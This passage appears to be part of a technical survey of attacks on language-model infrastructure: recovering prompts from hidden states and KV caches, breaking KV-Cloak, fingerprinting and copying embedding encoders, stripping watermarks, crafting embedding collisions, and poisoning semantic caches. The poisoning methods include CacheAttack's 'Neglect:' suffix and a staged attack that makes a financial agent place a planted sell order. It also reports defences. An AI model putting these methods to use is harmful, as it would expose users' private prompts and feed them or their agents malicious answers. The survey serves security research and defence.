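Simple defences did not help much. When each participant added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the states, the attack still recovered 79.5% of tokens, even though the noise made the model's writing much worse. Rounding the states to eight bits also left the attack accurate. Rounding to four bits reduced the attack's accuracy considerably but badly damaged the writing.

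### Removing information before sending it

*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) proposes a defence for when a user's device runs a model's first four layers and sends the hidden states to a cloud server. After each of these layers, a small network called an adapter compresses every hidden state into as few as 256 numbers and then expands it again. During training, a classifier learns to recover tokens from the states, while the adapters are trained to prevent this without making the model's predictions worse.

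The defence rests on a general limit. Let Z be the states the server receives, N the number of possible prompts, and I(x; Z) the mutual information, which measures in bits how much Z reveals about the prompt x. Then any attack satisfies

P(attacker recovers x) ≤ (I(x; Z) + 1) / log₂ N

Reducing I(x; Z) therefore lowers the best success rate any attack can achieve. But Noorbakhsh and colleagues can't calculate I(x; Z) directly, so they estimate it with the classifier.

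The formula also explains why each adapter replaces the state instead of adding a small correction to it. If h is the original state and the adapter sends h + δ(h), different original states usually still produce different results, so the attacker can in principle work back to h. In their tests, adapters of this kind reduced the accuracy of the classifier used in training to about 50%, but a new classifier recovered more than 85% of tokens, which shows that the adapters had not removed the information.

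The table shows how a newly trained classifier performed against the squeezing adapters on LLaMA-2-7B, using 256 numbers and a medium privacy setting. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Texts | Tokens recovered, without and with adapters | Perplexity, without and with adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Airline reviews | 92.4% → 63.4% | 33.7 → 90.1 |
| Medical notes | 88.7% → 53.7% | 25.9 → 60.1 |
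| Legal cases | 96.7% → 53.8% | 7.8 → 11.9 |

In their comparison with other defences, Noorbakhsh and colleagues list about 51% for all three, which matches their results for the classifier used in training. The adapters add only 5.6% to 8.4% to the response time, so the main drawback is worse predictions. More than half of the tokens also remain recoverable, though many are common words. At the strongest privacy setting illustrated in the paper, an attacker still recovered 54% to 58% of the less common tokens, which include names and medical terms.

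Without adapters, running more layers on the user's device added little protection. A new classifier recovered 84.7% of tokens from medical notes after four layers and 81.1% after sixteen.

### KV-Cloak and how it failed

Luo and colleagues designed KV-Cloak to protect caches without changing the model's answers. For a block of b tokens, let V be the matrix with one cached vector per row. KV-Cloak stores

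C = SP(VM + A)

where M is a secret matrix that mixes the numbers within each row, A adds a secret marker to one row, P shuffles the rows, and S is a secret matrix that mixes the rows together. The software chooses a new P for every block but keeps the other secrets. A legitimate user can undo S, find the marker by its unusually large numbers and subtract it. The rows can stay shuffled, because the model's attention calculation doesn't depend on their order.

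KV-Cloak reduced the scores of all three attacks by Luo and colleagues to about the level of random text and barely changed the model's accuracy. It added about 15 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache, compared with about 3,000 milliseconds for standard AES encryption. Luo and colleagues measured both with a simple, unoptimized implementation, so AES might be considerably faster in practice. Their security argument relied on the number of ways to shuffle the b tokens in each block, which is b!, or about 2 × 10¹³ for 16 tokens.

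Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, broke KV-Cloak in November 2026 with a prompt that repeats one token. In the first layer, a value vector depends only on its own token, so all the rows of V are then the same and shuffling them changes nothing. Only the marker moves, and a 16-token block has 16 possible states instead of 2 × 10¹³. Subtracting one state from another cancels the repeated token:

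C₁ − C₂ = (s₁ − s₂)aᵀ

Here a is the marker's row of numbers, and s₁ and s₂ are columns of S. From these differences and the known vector of the repeated token, the attacker can work out a, M and the columns of S. Luo and colleagues added the marker because they knew repeated tokens would make the shuffle useless, but it exposed the other secrets.

The attacker can then unmask other users' blocks and look up each row in a list of first-layer value vectors for the whole vocabulary. The lookup doesn't need an inverse matrix, so it also works on models with grouped-query attention. Yi and colleagues recovered every token of 3,000 real prompts on eleven models. A repeated prompt of 2,048 tokens was enough to find the secrets in all 100 trials on one model.

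The lookup does not give the order of the tokens within each block, so Yi and colleagues used a language model to arrange them. The resulting texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.947 to the originals. The attack can identify some secrets without the order. In 100 made-up cases, it picked the right password, card number or similar value from 100 candidates 97.5% of the time.

The attack requires that the attacker can read the protected caches of both their own prompt and the victim's, and that KV-Cloak used the same secrets for both. Yi and colleagues did not measure how often real systems meet this condition. When they changed the secrets, recovery fell to 0.4% until they repeated the first step. Changing the secrets often would therefore limit the damage from each attack. Yi and colleagues propose authenticated encryption instead, although Luo and colleagues had rejected encryption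 as too slow.

### Agents that share caches

When AI agents exchange KV caches instead of text, the receiving agent doesn't have to process the text again. But a cache can pass on private information that the sender would have left out of a message. *LCGuard* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to transform each cache before an agent sends it. The network learns to keep the cache useful for the task while preventing a decoder from reconstructing the sender's private input.

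In a chain of four agents based on Qwen3-4B, LCGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 87.1% to 21.6%. The helpfulness score fell from 0.78 to 0.71, and task accuracy from 0.72 to 0.71. A method that adds noise to the caches allowed 33.2% of attacks to succeed and reduced helpfulness to 0.285. On LLaMA-8B, LCGuard reduced the success rate from 76.0% to 28.5%, but helpfulness fell more, from 0.835 to 0.691.

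Asif and colleagues got better protection by training against an attacker who sees every cache in the system. When they protected each exchange separately, attacks succeeded 25.9% of the time in the Qwen3-4B chain, because an attacker can combine information from several caches. As with Noorbakhsh and colleagues' adapters, these rates depend on the decoder used to measure them, and a stronger decoder might recover more from the same caches.

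## Identifying and copying an embedding model

Many attacks on embeddings depend on knowing which encoder produced them. Vec2Text has to query that encoder, and two texts that collide under one encoder may not collide under another. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested poisoning on a collection of 156,777 technical documents from a network security vendor. Poisoned documents written for general security collections and optimised on the wrong encoder never appeared in the search results. Documents optimised on the right encoder ranked first or second in all three test scenarios. The first set also had the wrong vocabulary for the collection, so the encoder may not explain the whole difference.

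An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a system uses can try to identify it from search results. An attacker who can query the encoder directly can train a copy, then run and inspect that copy freely.

### The embedding inference attack

Two good encoders often return different documents for the same query. Raelijohn and colleagues use these differences to work out which encoder a search system uses. They make two assumptions: the system searches a public collection of documents, and its encoder is on the attacker's list of candidates. The attacker sees which documents the system returns, but not their order, scores or vectors. The attack has five steps:

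1. The attacker encodes the public documents with every candidate.
2. The attacker sends a query to the system, which returns a set V of k documents.
3. The attacker runs the same query with each candidate and gets a set C.
4. For each candidate, the attacker computes the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in at least one: J = |V ∩ C| / |V ∪ C|.
5. The attacker eliminates every candidate with J below 1 and repeats steps 2 to 5 until only one is left.

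Suppose the system returns documents 1, 2 and 3. Candidates X and Z return the same three, so J = 3/3 = 1 for both. Candidate Y returns 1, 2 and 4. Y and the system share two of the four distinct documents they return, so J = 2/4 = 0.5 and the attacker eliminates Y. For the next query, the system and X both return 5, 6 and 7, but Z returns 5, 8 and 9. J is 1/5 for Z, so the attacker eliminates it and only X remains.

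Raelijohn and colleagues tested 13 open encoders on about 7,400 web passages, using 7,433 questions that a language model wrote about the passages. When each question returned three documents, any one of 1,249 questions (17%) was enough to distinguish all 13 encoders. An attacker picking questions at random would need about six on average to find one of these, and fewer by combining questions that each eliminate some candidates. With five returned documents, 61% of the questions could each distinguish all the encoders.

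Strange inputs worked even better. The researchers tried 11 strings of random letters, 11 instructions such as "Short answer only" and 11 questions about the system itself. Each of the 33 inputs distinguished the encoders, so one query can be enough. In a test on AnythingLLM, an open-source RAG system, the language model generally refused to answer the random strings, but the system still returned the documents it had retrieved.

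It is less clear how well the attack works when the target system uses a reranker. When the researchers added one to the target but not to the candidates, the number of successful questions rose to 1,860, and 27 of the 33 strange inputs still worked. But the published counts cover only how often the wrong candidates' results differ from the target's, so they don't show that a reranker helps the attacker. The reranker picks three documents from the encoder's top 25, so even the right candidate's top three may differ from what the system returns, and step 5 would then eliminate the right candidate.

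An operator can also discard documents whose cosine similarity to the query is below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, only 580 questions and none of the strange inputs could be used to tell all the encoders apart. At 0.75, only eight questions could. The effect on retrieval depends on the encoder. With LaBSE, a threshold of 0.5 reduced the share of relevant documents in the first 1,000 results from 54% to 15%. With E5-large-v2, even a threshold of 0.75 did not reduce this share, because nearly all of the top 1,000 documents scored above it, so the threshold hides almost nothing for such an encoder.

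### Identification from the answers alone

*The TellTail of Embeddings* drops both assumptions. It tests 53 encoders, but the attacker has only 19 of them as candidates, so the correct result for the other 34 is "unknown".

If the system shows the passages it retrieves, the attacker can collect them and use them in place of the full collection. When the passages came in order of rank, 20 ordinary questions and the top two passages for each were enough to classify all 53 encoders correctly. Without the order, accuracy was at most 58% with 20 questions on varied subjects, but about 95% with 20 questions about Harry Potter and five passages per question. Questions on a single subject retrieve many similar passages, and encoders differ more in how they rank those.

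If the system shows only its final answer, the attacker prepares ten queries for each candidate encoder, or 190 in total. Each query asks the language model to describe the retrieved passages, mentions an unrelated subject such as George Washington, and ends with 30 tokens that move the query's embedding towards passages about Harry Potter. The attacker chooses these tokens to work on one candidate and, ideally, no other. Words related to Harry Potter would work on many encoders, so the search excludes them. If enough of a candidate's ten queries produce answers about Harry Potter, the attacker has identified the encoder.

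This method was right for 49 of the 53 encoders, or 92.5%. Always guessing "unknown" would have scored 64%. On OpenWebUI, a popular RAG application, with a reranker switched on, the method identified 16 of the 19 candidates and correctly rejected 28 of the 34 unknown encoders. Accuracy fell mostly because OpenWebUI rewrites users' queries before searching. The reranker made little difference. The attacker needs to know one subject that the collection covers.

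### Copying an encoder through its API

In model extraction, an attacker sends many texts to an encoder, collects the vectors and trains a "student" model to produce the same vectors. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, copied two commercial encoders this way, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and embed-english-v3.0 from the AI company Cohere. They used 8.7 million passages and search queries from MS MARCO. Their larger student was a version of BERT with 340 million parameters, and they added a final layer to give its vectors the right length. If tᵢ is the commercial encoder's vector for the i-th text and sᵢ is the student's, training minimises

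−(1/n) Σ cos(tᵢ, sᵢ)

The vectors cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. Renting a GPU for the 268 hours of training cost about $198, so each copy cost less than $300.

The table compares the larger students with the originals. The scores are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results.

| Test | Cohere, original → copy | OpenAI, original → copy |
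|---|---|---|
| Web passages like those in training | 71.1 → 71.8 | 71.7 → 68.8 |
| 17 other collections | 52.8 → 47.1 | 52.5 → 46.7 |
| 17 other collections, copy encodes only the queries | 52.8 → 51.9 | 52.5 → 47.4 |

Tamber and colleagues conclude that they can replicate the commercial encoders' retrieval quality. This holds for text like the training data, but the copies lost about a tenth of the score on other collections. The last row matters most for an attacker who has stolen a database, because the copy of Cohere's encoder could search the original's vectors almost as well as the original could, without sending any queries to Cohere.

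Cohere's encoder was easier to copy. With only 100,000 training examples, which cost about a dollar, a smaller student scored 67.5 on the web passages, compared with 59.4 for the OpenAI copy. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere built its encoder on BERT, which they also used for their students, because Cohere's public tokenizer is BERT's. They recommend that companies start from a model that outsiders can't guess. *BESA* (2025) extends this theft to encoders whose operators distort the returned vectors as a defence.

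A student model imitates the original without revealing its weights. Carlini and colleagues recovered some weights directly in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Using only queries, they extracted the final projection layer of language models and found the size of the hidden states in OpenAI models. According to Tamber and colleagues, Carlini's team knew of no immediate practical use for the attack.

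### Watermarks that a copy inherits

A provider can add a hidden signal, or watermark, to the vectors it returns. A student model trained on those vectors learns to reproduce the signal, and the provider can later test a suspected copy for it. This helps to prove copying but does not prevent it. To run the test, the provider must find the copy and be able to query it, so a watermark does not help against an attacker who keeps the copy private and uses it to prepare other attacks.

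Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Copying My Model?*, introduced the first watermark for embedding services, EmbMarker. The provider secretly chooses 20 moderately common trigger words and a target vector t. If a text contains q different trigger words, up to a maximum of four, the provider mixes t into its embedding e and scales the result to length one:

e′ = normalise((1 − q/4) e + (q/4) t)

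A text with one trigger word therefore gets a vector that is three parts e to one part t, and a text with four gets t itself. Few ordinary texts contain more than one trigger word, so the watermark barely affects customers. In tests on four collections, it changed the accuracy of classifiers built on the vectors by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

To check a suspected copy, the provider sends it texts made only of trigger words and texts with no trigger words. In copies trained on watermarked vectors, the average cosine similarity to t was 0.04 to 0.13 higher for the texts with triggers. In copies trained on ordinary vectors, the difference was less than 0.01 in either direction. Peng and colleagues treat a p-value below 0.005 as evidence of copying, where the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if there is no watermark.

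### How attackers remove the signal

EmbMarker adds the same secret vector to the embeddings of many unrelated texts, which makes those embeddings slightly too similar to one another. In *WARDEN*, Shetty, Teng and colleagues (2024) used this excess similarity to remove the watermark before training a copy. Their attack clusters the collected embeddings and looks for pairs that are much more similar than an ordinary public encoder would make them. It then finds the main directions that the suspicious embeddings share and removes those directions from every embedding. Together, the removed directions reproduced the secret vector almost exactly, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. On film reviews, the attack reduced the watermark's effect from 0.036 to 0.010 and the classifier's accuracy from 93.1% to 90.5%.

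Shetty and colleagues responded with WARDEN, a watermark that uses several secret targets, each with its own trigger words. This gives an attacker more targets to find. But the provider counts a match with any one target as evidence of copying, so each extra target raises the chance of a false alarm.

Both watermarks depend on particular words, which an attacker can change. In *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models*, Shetty (2025) used a language model or translation system to paraphrase each text several times, sent the paraphrases to the encoder, and averaged the resulting vectors. Many paraphrases drop the trigger words, which weakens the watermark. Shetty's alternative, WET, uses no trigger words. The provider multiplies every vector by a secret matrix. To check a suspected copy, the provider reverses the multiplication on the copy's vectors and compares the results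 with the original vectors.

An attacker can also alter the vectors the finished copy returns. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* that rotating them all by the same amount leaves the cosine between any two unchanged, so the copy works as well as before. But rotation does change their cosine with the secret target. If the target is (1, 0) and the copy returns (0.8, 0.6) for a text with triggers, the cosine is 0.8. After a quarter turn, the copy returns (−0.6, 0.8) and the cosine is −0.6. Rotation also defeats WET, because reversing the secret multiplication no longer gives the original vector.

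This argument assumes that the provider compares the copy's vectors with a stored target. If the target is the embedding of a real text, the provider can instead encode that text with the copy. The rotation then applies to both vectors, so their cosine stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues propose POSTER, a method that does not use a watermark. The provider gives the same texts to its own model and the suspect model, finds the rotation, scaling and shift that best line up the two sets of vectors, and measures the remaining distance. Dar found that a rotation could match nearly all texts between independently trained encoders, so similar geometry does not prove copying. POSTER therefore compares this distance with the suspect's distances to several innocent models. But it fits the alignment only to the provider's model, which could make an innocent suspect look closer to that model than to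 the others.

### Watermarks based on meaning

*RegionMarker* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses regions of the embedding space as triggers instead of words. The provider projects each vector into a smaller secret space, divides that space into regions and chooses some of them at random. Any text whose projected vector falls in a chosen region gets a watermark, and a paraphrase usually stays in the same region. On film reviews, the watermark survived clustering, paraphrasing and changes to the order or number of dimensions, with success defined as a p-value below 0.05. The result after clustering would not meet Peng and colleagues' limit of 0.005.

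False alarms may be a bigger problem. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*, rebuilt RegionMarker from its description and tested it on models trained on vectors without a watermark. The rebuilt version wrongly detected a watermark on three of four collections. They had no official code, so their version may differ from the original.

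Their own design, GeoMark, uses the embedding of one real text as the target. The provider picks five other embeddings, called anchors, that are far from the target and from one another. When a text's embedding is near an anchor, the provider adds a watermark that moves it towards the target. These embeddings start far from the target, so they are unlikely to be close to it by chance. GeoMark gave no false alarms in the same test.

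Chen and colleagues also compared GeoMark with three earlier watermarks, including EspeW, which changes only some of the numbers in each vector. The table shows the number of collections, out of four, in which the provider could still detect copying (p < 0.05) after each attack.

| Attack | WARDEN | EspeW | WET | GeoMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering and removal | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Paraphrasing by a translation model | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
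| Paraphrasing by GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Shifting the order of the numbers | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Keeping only the first 1,024 numbers | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Paraphrasing did less damage here than Shetty's results suggest, as WARDEN failed in only one of eight tests. Yang and colleagues found that WARDEN failed against both kinds of paraphrasing on film reviews, but Chen and colleagues found that it survived the translation model on the same collection.

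GeoMark's perfect record covers attacks that researchers developed against earlier watermarks, and an attacker who knows how GeoMark works might design a better one. *HaloMark* (2026) points out that EmbMarker, WARDEN, EspeW and WET were not designed for an attacker who has both the original and the watermarked vectors for many texts. Such an attacker could compare each pair to see what the provider had changed.

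## Collisions between inputs with different meanings

An attacker who has identified or copied an encoder can search for collisions on their own computer. Exact collisions are extremely rare, at least between the hidden states that Nikolaou and colleagues studied, but most systems accept near matches. A system that accepts any cosine similarity of 0.8 or more treats every vector within about 37 degrees of a stored vector as the same input.

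A random direction in 384 dimensions has less than a 1 in 10⁸⁰ chance of falling within those 37 degrees. But encoders do not give texts random directions, and an attacker can score each attempt and keep the changes that bring it closer to the target.

This kind of search doesn't work against a cryptographic hash. Any small change to the input scrambles the output, so an almost correct guess gets a code as different from the target's as any other guess would, and the attacker can't tell that it was close.

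Weaker hashes allow exact collisions. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Cache Me, Catch You*, attacked vLLM's prefix cache, which reuses earlier computation when two prompts begin with the same text. vLLM looked up the text with a fast hash that was not designed to resist attackers. They found colliding text in about 30 minutes on two processor cores, and the attack then hit the cache every time. A cryptographic hash prevents this, but it would make similarity search impossible.

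### Colliding texts

Song and colleagues describe semantic collisions as the inverse of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model's output very different. Their 2020 attack searches for a collision as follows:

1. Each position in the new text starts as a "soft word", a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. The weights can change gradually, so the attacker uses the model's gradients to raise the similarity score.
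2. A beam search replaces the mixtures with real words from left to right.
3. The resulting text becomes the starting point for another round, until the score stops rising.

To keep the texts unrelated, Song and colleagues excluded the target's content words and the 500 to 2,000 other words that the model rated most similar to it. One target was the question of whether cannabis oil cures cancer. The colliding text began "Pay off your mortgage" and continued with a jumble of words, including "marijuana", which the exclusion had missed. The model was at least 99% confident that the two were paraphrases.

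In a test on news search, inserting colliding sentences into irrelevant articles ranked between 900 and 1,000 moved their median rank from about 1,000 to about 10. The ranking model read the query and each sentence together instead of comparing their embeddings. The attack also worked on a chat system that did compare embeddings, which ranked the colliding text first among possible replies 99.8% of the time.

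These texts are mostly gibberish, so a filter can catch them by their high perplexity. Song and colleagues therefore made a second version of the attack that also favours words that a language model assigns high probability. It put only 12% of the irrelevant articles in the top ten, compared with 50% for the first version. But a filter strict enough to catch 90% of these more fluent texts would also reject 14% to 95% of genuine ones, depending on the task.

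None of the collisions found on BERT also worked on RoBERTa, a separately trained language model.

### Images and sounds that match unrelated text

An attacker has more freedom with an image than with a text, because they can change every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, attacked encoders that put images, sounds and text in one embedding space. Given an image x and an unrelated text y, they look for a small change δ that minimises

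1 − cos(φ(x + δ), φ(y))

where φ is the encoder for each type of input and no pixel may change by more than a set amount.

The attack was tested on 100 photographs, each with a randomly chosen false label. An attacker with white-box access to the ImageBind encoder could get 93% of the photographs classified under the false label by changing each pixel by at most 1 part in 255. With changes of up to 16 parts in 255, the rate was 100%, and the average cosine similarity between image and label was 0.96. Genuine photographs of the labelled objects scored only 0.29, so raising the similarity threshold would reject the real images first.

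The attacker doesn't need to know what an application will do with the embedding. When an image generator made new pictures from the altered photographs' embeddings, a separate classifier gave 64% of them the false label. The same method had success rates of 99% to 100% on sound recordings at moderate levels of added noise.

Attacks without access to the target model's weights had mixed results. Images that Zhang, Jha and colleagues prepared using two open encoders fooled ImageBind every time and a partly trained version of AudioCLIP 90% of the time, but they did not transfer to the finished AudioCLIP. Only 3% transferred directly to Amazon's commercial Titan encoder. A search that started from these images and queried Titan raised the rate to 42% of 50 images. The search cost about $1.08 per image, or roughly 18,000 queries at Amazon's price.

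Compressing each image as a JPEG before encoding it reduced the attack's success on ImageBind from 100% to 5%. When Zhang, Jha and colleagues included an approximation of JPEG compression in their search, the rate rose to 88%.

Images can also collide exactly if software discards information before comparing them. Wu, Ying and colleagues found that vLLM identified images by hashing their pixel values without their dimensions. Six pixels arranged in two rows of three could therefore have the same hash as the same six in three rows of two. vLLM used a cryptographic hash, but no hash function can distinguish identical inputs. vLLM's developers have since adopted fixes the researchers proposed.

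### Semantic caches as fuzzy hashes

Semantic caches are an attractive target because a single match can determine the entire answer. The cache sends the stored answer straight to the user, whereas in a RAG system a language model still reads the retrieved text and may reject it. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba offer semantic caches in their cloud services.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues call the embedding in a semantic cache a fuzzy hash, because it serves as a lookup key but is meant to match similar inputs. Most of these caches use a cosine threshold. Some semantic KV caches, which reuse a model's keys and values instead of its final answer, use locality-sensitive hashing. This method divides the space with random planes and records which side of each plane a vector is on:

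h(p) = sign(R φ(p))

where the rows of R define the planes. Two prompts match if all their signs agree.

If one plane tests whether a vector's first number is positive and another tests whether the first number is larger than the second, then A = (0.8, 0.6) and P = (0.96, 0.28) from the earlier example pass both tests and get the same key. B = (0.6, 0.8) fails the second test and gets a different key, even though its cosine with A (0.96) is higher than P's (0.94). Under this rule, an attacker needs a vector on the same side of every plane as the target, and being closer to the target does not guarantee that.

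### Wrong answers without an attacker

A semantic cache also makes mistakes on ordinary questions. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, give the example of asking how to pause a subscription and asking how to cancel it. The two questions can score as highly similar but need different answers.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues derive a minimum for the share of such wrong hits:

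P(wrong | hit) ≥ 1 − P(correct to reuse) / P(hit)

A cache hit is correct only if reuse is correct for that query, so correct hits cannot outnumber the queries for which reuse is correct. If 30% of queries hit and reuse is correct for 24% of all queries, then at most 24 of every 30 hits are correct and at least 20% are wrong. The share of wrong hits is higher if the cache misses some of the queries it could have answered correctly.

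Xin and Abouelseoud's measurements can be used to test this bound. They replayed 150,000 search queries and 60,000 chat prompts, and counted a hit as correct if the dataset listed both queries as equivalent. At a threshold of 0.80, 85.6% of the search queries hit and 34.3% of all search queries got a wrong answer, so 51.3% were correct hits. Reuse might also have been correct for some of the 14.4% that missed, so P(correct to reuse) was between 51.3% and 65.7%. The higher figure gives a bound of 1 − 65.7/85.6, or 23%. The table compares bounds calculated this way with the actual shares.

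| Queries and threshold | Queries that hit | Hits that were wrong | Minimum from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 0.80 | 85.6% | 40% | 23% |
| Search, 0.97 | 28.1% | 17% | none |
| Chat, 0.80 | 99.7% | 11% | 11% |
| Chat, 0.97 | 72.8% | 7% | none |

The bound holds in every case, but it is useful only at the loose threshold. At the 0.97 threshold, fewer queries hit than could correctly reuse an answer, so the formula gives a negative number, even though 7% to 17% of the hits were wrong. The real error rates may be somewhat lower, because a human check found the datasets' labels unreliable for very similar queries.

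The share of wrong hits also depends on which queries a cache stores. In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that 84% of hits were wrong on the same collection of chat prompts at a threshold of 0.90. One likely reason for the difference between the two results is that Xin and Abouelseoud added every query to the cache, while the cache Zhang, Yao and colleagues describe stores only misses. If a new question wrongly matches an old one, a cache of this second kind never stores the new question, so later paraphrases of it have no correct entry to match.

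Some caches let the operator set a limit on the error rate. Xin and Abouelseoud tested one of them, vCache, with a limit of 7%. It gave wrong answers to less than 1% of queries, but it answered at most 3.6% of queries from the cache. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) attributes such unused error allowance partly to a rule that each entry must collect four labels of its own before the cache can reuse it. Setting a single threshold from early traffic avoids the wait, but the error rate can exceed the limit when users' questions change.

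The bound applies to these ordinary errors. It does not measure an attacker's success, because it averages over the queries users happen to send, while an attacker chooses a query for its effect. It also holds for any lookup rule, including one based on a cryptographic hash, so it does not by itself show that semantic caches are easy to attack.

### How CacheAttack works

CacheAttack, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, targets a cache that several customers share. The attacker can send prompts and time the replies, but cannot see or edit the stored entries, and cannot see the encoder or the threshold. The attacker must also guess a question that a victim will ask.

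The attacker sends a prompt containing a malicious instruction, and the cache stores the language model's response under that prompt's embedding. When the victim later asks the chosen question, its embedding matches the stored one, and the cache returns the malicious response.

To produce the match, the attacker adds a suffix s to the malicious prompt m. If v is the victim's question and g is a surrogate encoder that the attacker runs locally, the search minimises

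1 − cos(g(m + s), g(v)) + λ · PPL(m + s)

The first term is the collision loss, which falls as the two embeddings get closer. PPL is the perplexity of the whole prompt under a language model, and λ sets how much fluency counts. The fluency term is meant to help the prompt pass filters that reject gibberish. The search uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace, for up to 1,000 steps. Every suffix begins with "Neglect:" so that the language model will ignore the suffix and follow the malicious instruction.

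For caches that use locality-sensitive hashing, the attacker needs a different collision loss. Their hash uses the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is no use for optimisation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues replace it with tanh, a smooth curve between the same two values, and minimise the squared difference between the two prompts' smoothed keys.

The attack has two versions, which differ in where the attacker tests the suffixes. CacheAttack-1 tests each one on the real service. The attacker plants the prompt, sends the victim's question and judges from the response time whether the question hit the cache. If it missed, the service stores the question with a correct answer, and this new entry would match the victim's question better than the planted one. The attacker therefore has to wait for the cache to expire before trying again. CacheAttack-2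 is faster and less conspicuous because it tests suffixes on the surrogate and uses the real service only to confirm one that works there.

### Results on chatbots and agents

Zhang, Liu and colleagues used 50 ordinary questions as the victims' queries and drew the malicious prompts from a set of 4,185. With a threshold of 0.8, CacheAttack-1 had an average hit rate of about 86% across a semantic cache and a semantic KV cache. CacheAttack-2, which they consider more practical, reached 83.1% and 80.4% on the two caches. In 77% of cases, the victim received a response that followed the malicious instruction. By comparison, a genetic algorithm, which improves suffixes through random changes and selection, reached hit rates of 34% to 36%.

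The choice of encoders probably helped the attack. The cache used a small E5 model, and the attacker's surrogate was a small BGE model. In a separate test of four encoders, suffixes that worked on BGE also worked on E5 86.9% of the time, the highest rate for any two different models. Suffixes that worked on E5 also worked on BGE 81.7% of the time. Suffixes also transferred well between MiniLM and GTE, in both directions. Success rates for the remaining combinations ranged from 50% to 60%.

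CacheAttack-2 nevertheless reached a hit rate of 78.2% on Amazon's service and 86.7% on Microsoft's, where the attacker had no access to the encoder.

In another test, the cache stored an AI agent's tool calls and their results. The attack hit the semantic cache 90.6% of the time, and the share of correct final answers fell from 87.0% to 3.2%. The agent's tool selection rate fell from 93.2% to 8.7%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues define the second figure as the share of calls to the attacker's tool, but that would mean the attack mostly failed. It is more likely the share of calls to the correct tool.

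They also staged an attack on a financial agent. The planted entry contained an order to sell 5,000 shares of a stock. When a victim asked for investment advice based on recent news, the agent reused the entry and placed the order.

### Poisoning a cache without optimisation

An attacker can also poison a cache without a surrogate or an optimised suffix. In *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the target question and add a request for the answer they want. For example, a question about the best VR headset might be followed by an instruction to introduce a little-known brand. The extended prompt and the original question are about the same subject, so their embeddings are close, but the stored answer is wrong for someone who asked only the question.

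This attack succeeded 76% to 93% of the time on the Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba services, depending on the wording. In tests, GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, also returned the planted answer for 95.7% of paraphrases of the target question.

If the cache already holds another user's query that is closer to the target question than the attacker's, it returns that entry instead. The attack became less successful as the stored queries became more similar to the target. Planted entries also expire, after ten seconds by default on Alibaba's service, so the attacker has to keep sending the prompt.

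### Defences and the hits they cost

Giving each user a separate cache prevents attacks between users, but it removes most of the benefit of caching, since one person seldom asks the same question twice. Raising the threshold also makes the cache less useful. In Xin and Abouelseoud's tests, raising it from 0.80 to 0.97 reduced the share of search queries answered from the cache from 85.6% to 28.1%.

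Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried key salting, in which the operator adds the same secret string to every prompt before encoding it. Ordinary paraphrases still match, but the attacker's surrogate no longer receives the same text as the real encoder. Salting lowered the hit rate by up to 21 percentage points on the semantic cache and 11 on the semantic KV cache, so most attacks still worked.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later got much better results from salting by also adjusting the threshold. They set each defence to reject about 5% of correct hits and tested it against three attacks: CacheAttack, the appended requests of Wu, Wang and colleagues, and new prompts that blend a false answer into a fluent question. The table shows the share of planted entries that each defence blocked and the time it added to each hit.

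| Defence | CacheAttack | Appended requests | Fluent prompts | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 95.5% | 37.2% | 24.0% | none |
| Key salting | 100% | 61.4% | 37.5% | none |
| Perplexity check | 42.5% | 2.4% | 4.6% | 79 ms |
| Language model as judge | 100% | 69.5% | 72.3% | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion Gain with answer check | 98.2% | 95.6% | 82.0% | 0.02 ms |

CacheAttack is fairly easy to stop with a well-chosen threshold because its prompts usually score lower than genuine paraphrases, though high enough to pass a loose threshold. The other two attacks are harder to stop because their prompts contain a version of the real question.

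Deletion Gain, the defence that Zhang, Yao and colleagues propose, looks for extra text in the stored prompt. If k is the stored prompt, q the user's question and s any shortened version of k, it computes

DG(k, q) = max cos(φ(s), φ(q)) − cos(φ(k), φ(q))

where the maximum is over all the shortened versions. Removing words from an honest paraphrase usually makes it less similar to the user's question. Removing the malicious part of a planted prompt makes it more similar, so DG is positive. Harmless additions such as "please answer briefly" also produce a positive value, so a second check looks for signs that the removed words influenced the stored answer. The cache rejects the hit only if both checks find a problem.

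The defence reduced CacheAttack's overall success rate from 91.6% to 1.4%. An attacker who optimised prompts against Deletion Gain succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 58.7% without the defence. In a replay of cache traffic, the share of queries answered from the cache fell from 100% to 92.6%. The defence rejected 3.5% of hits on real search queries and 30.6% on chat prompts, but most of the rejected chat hits were wrong.

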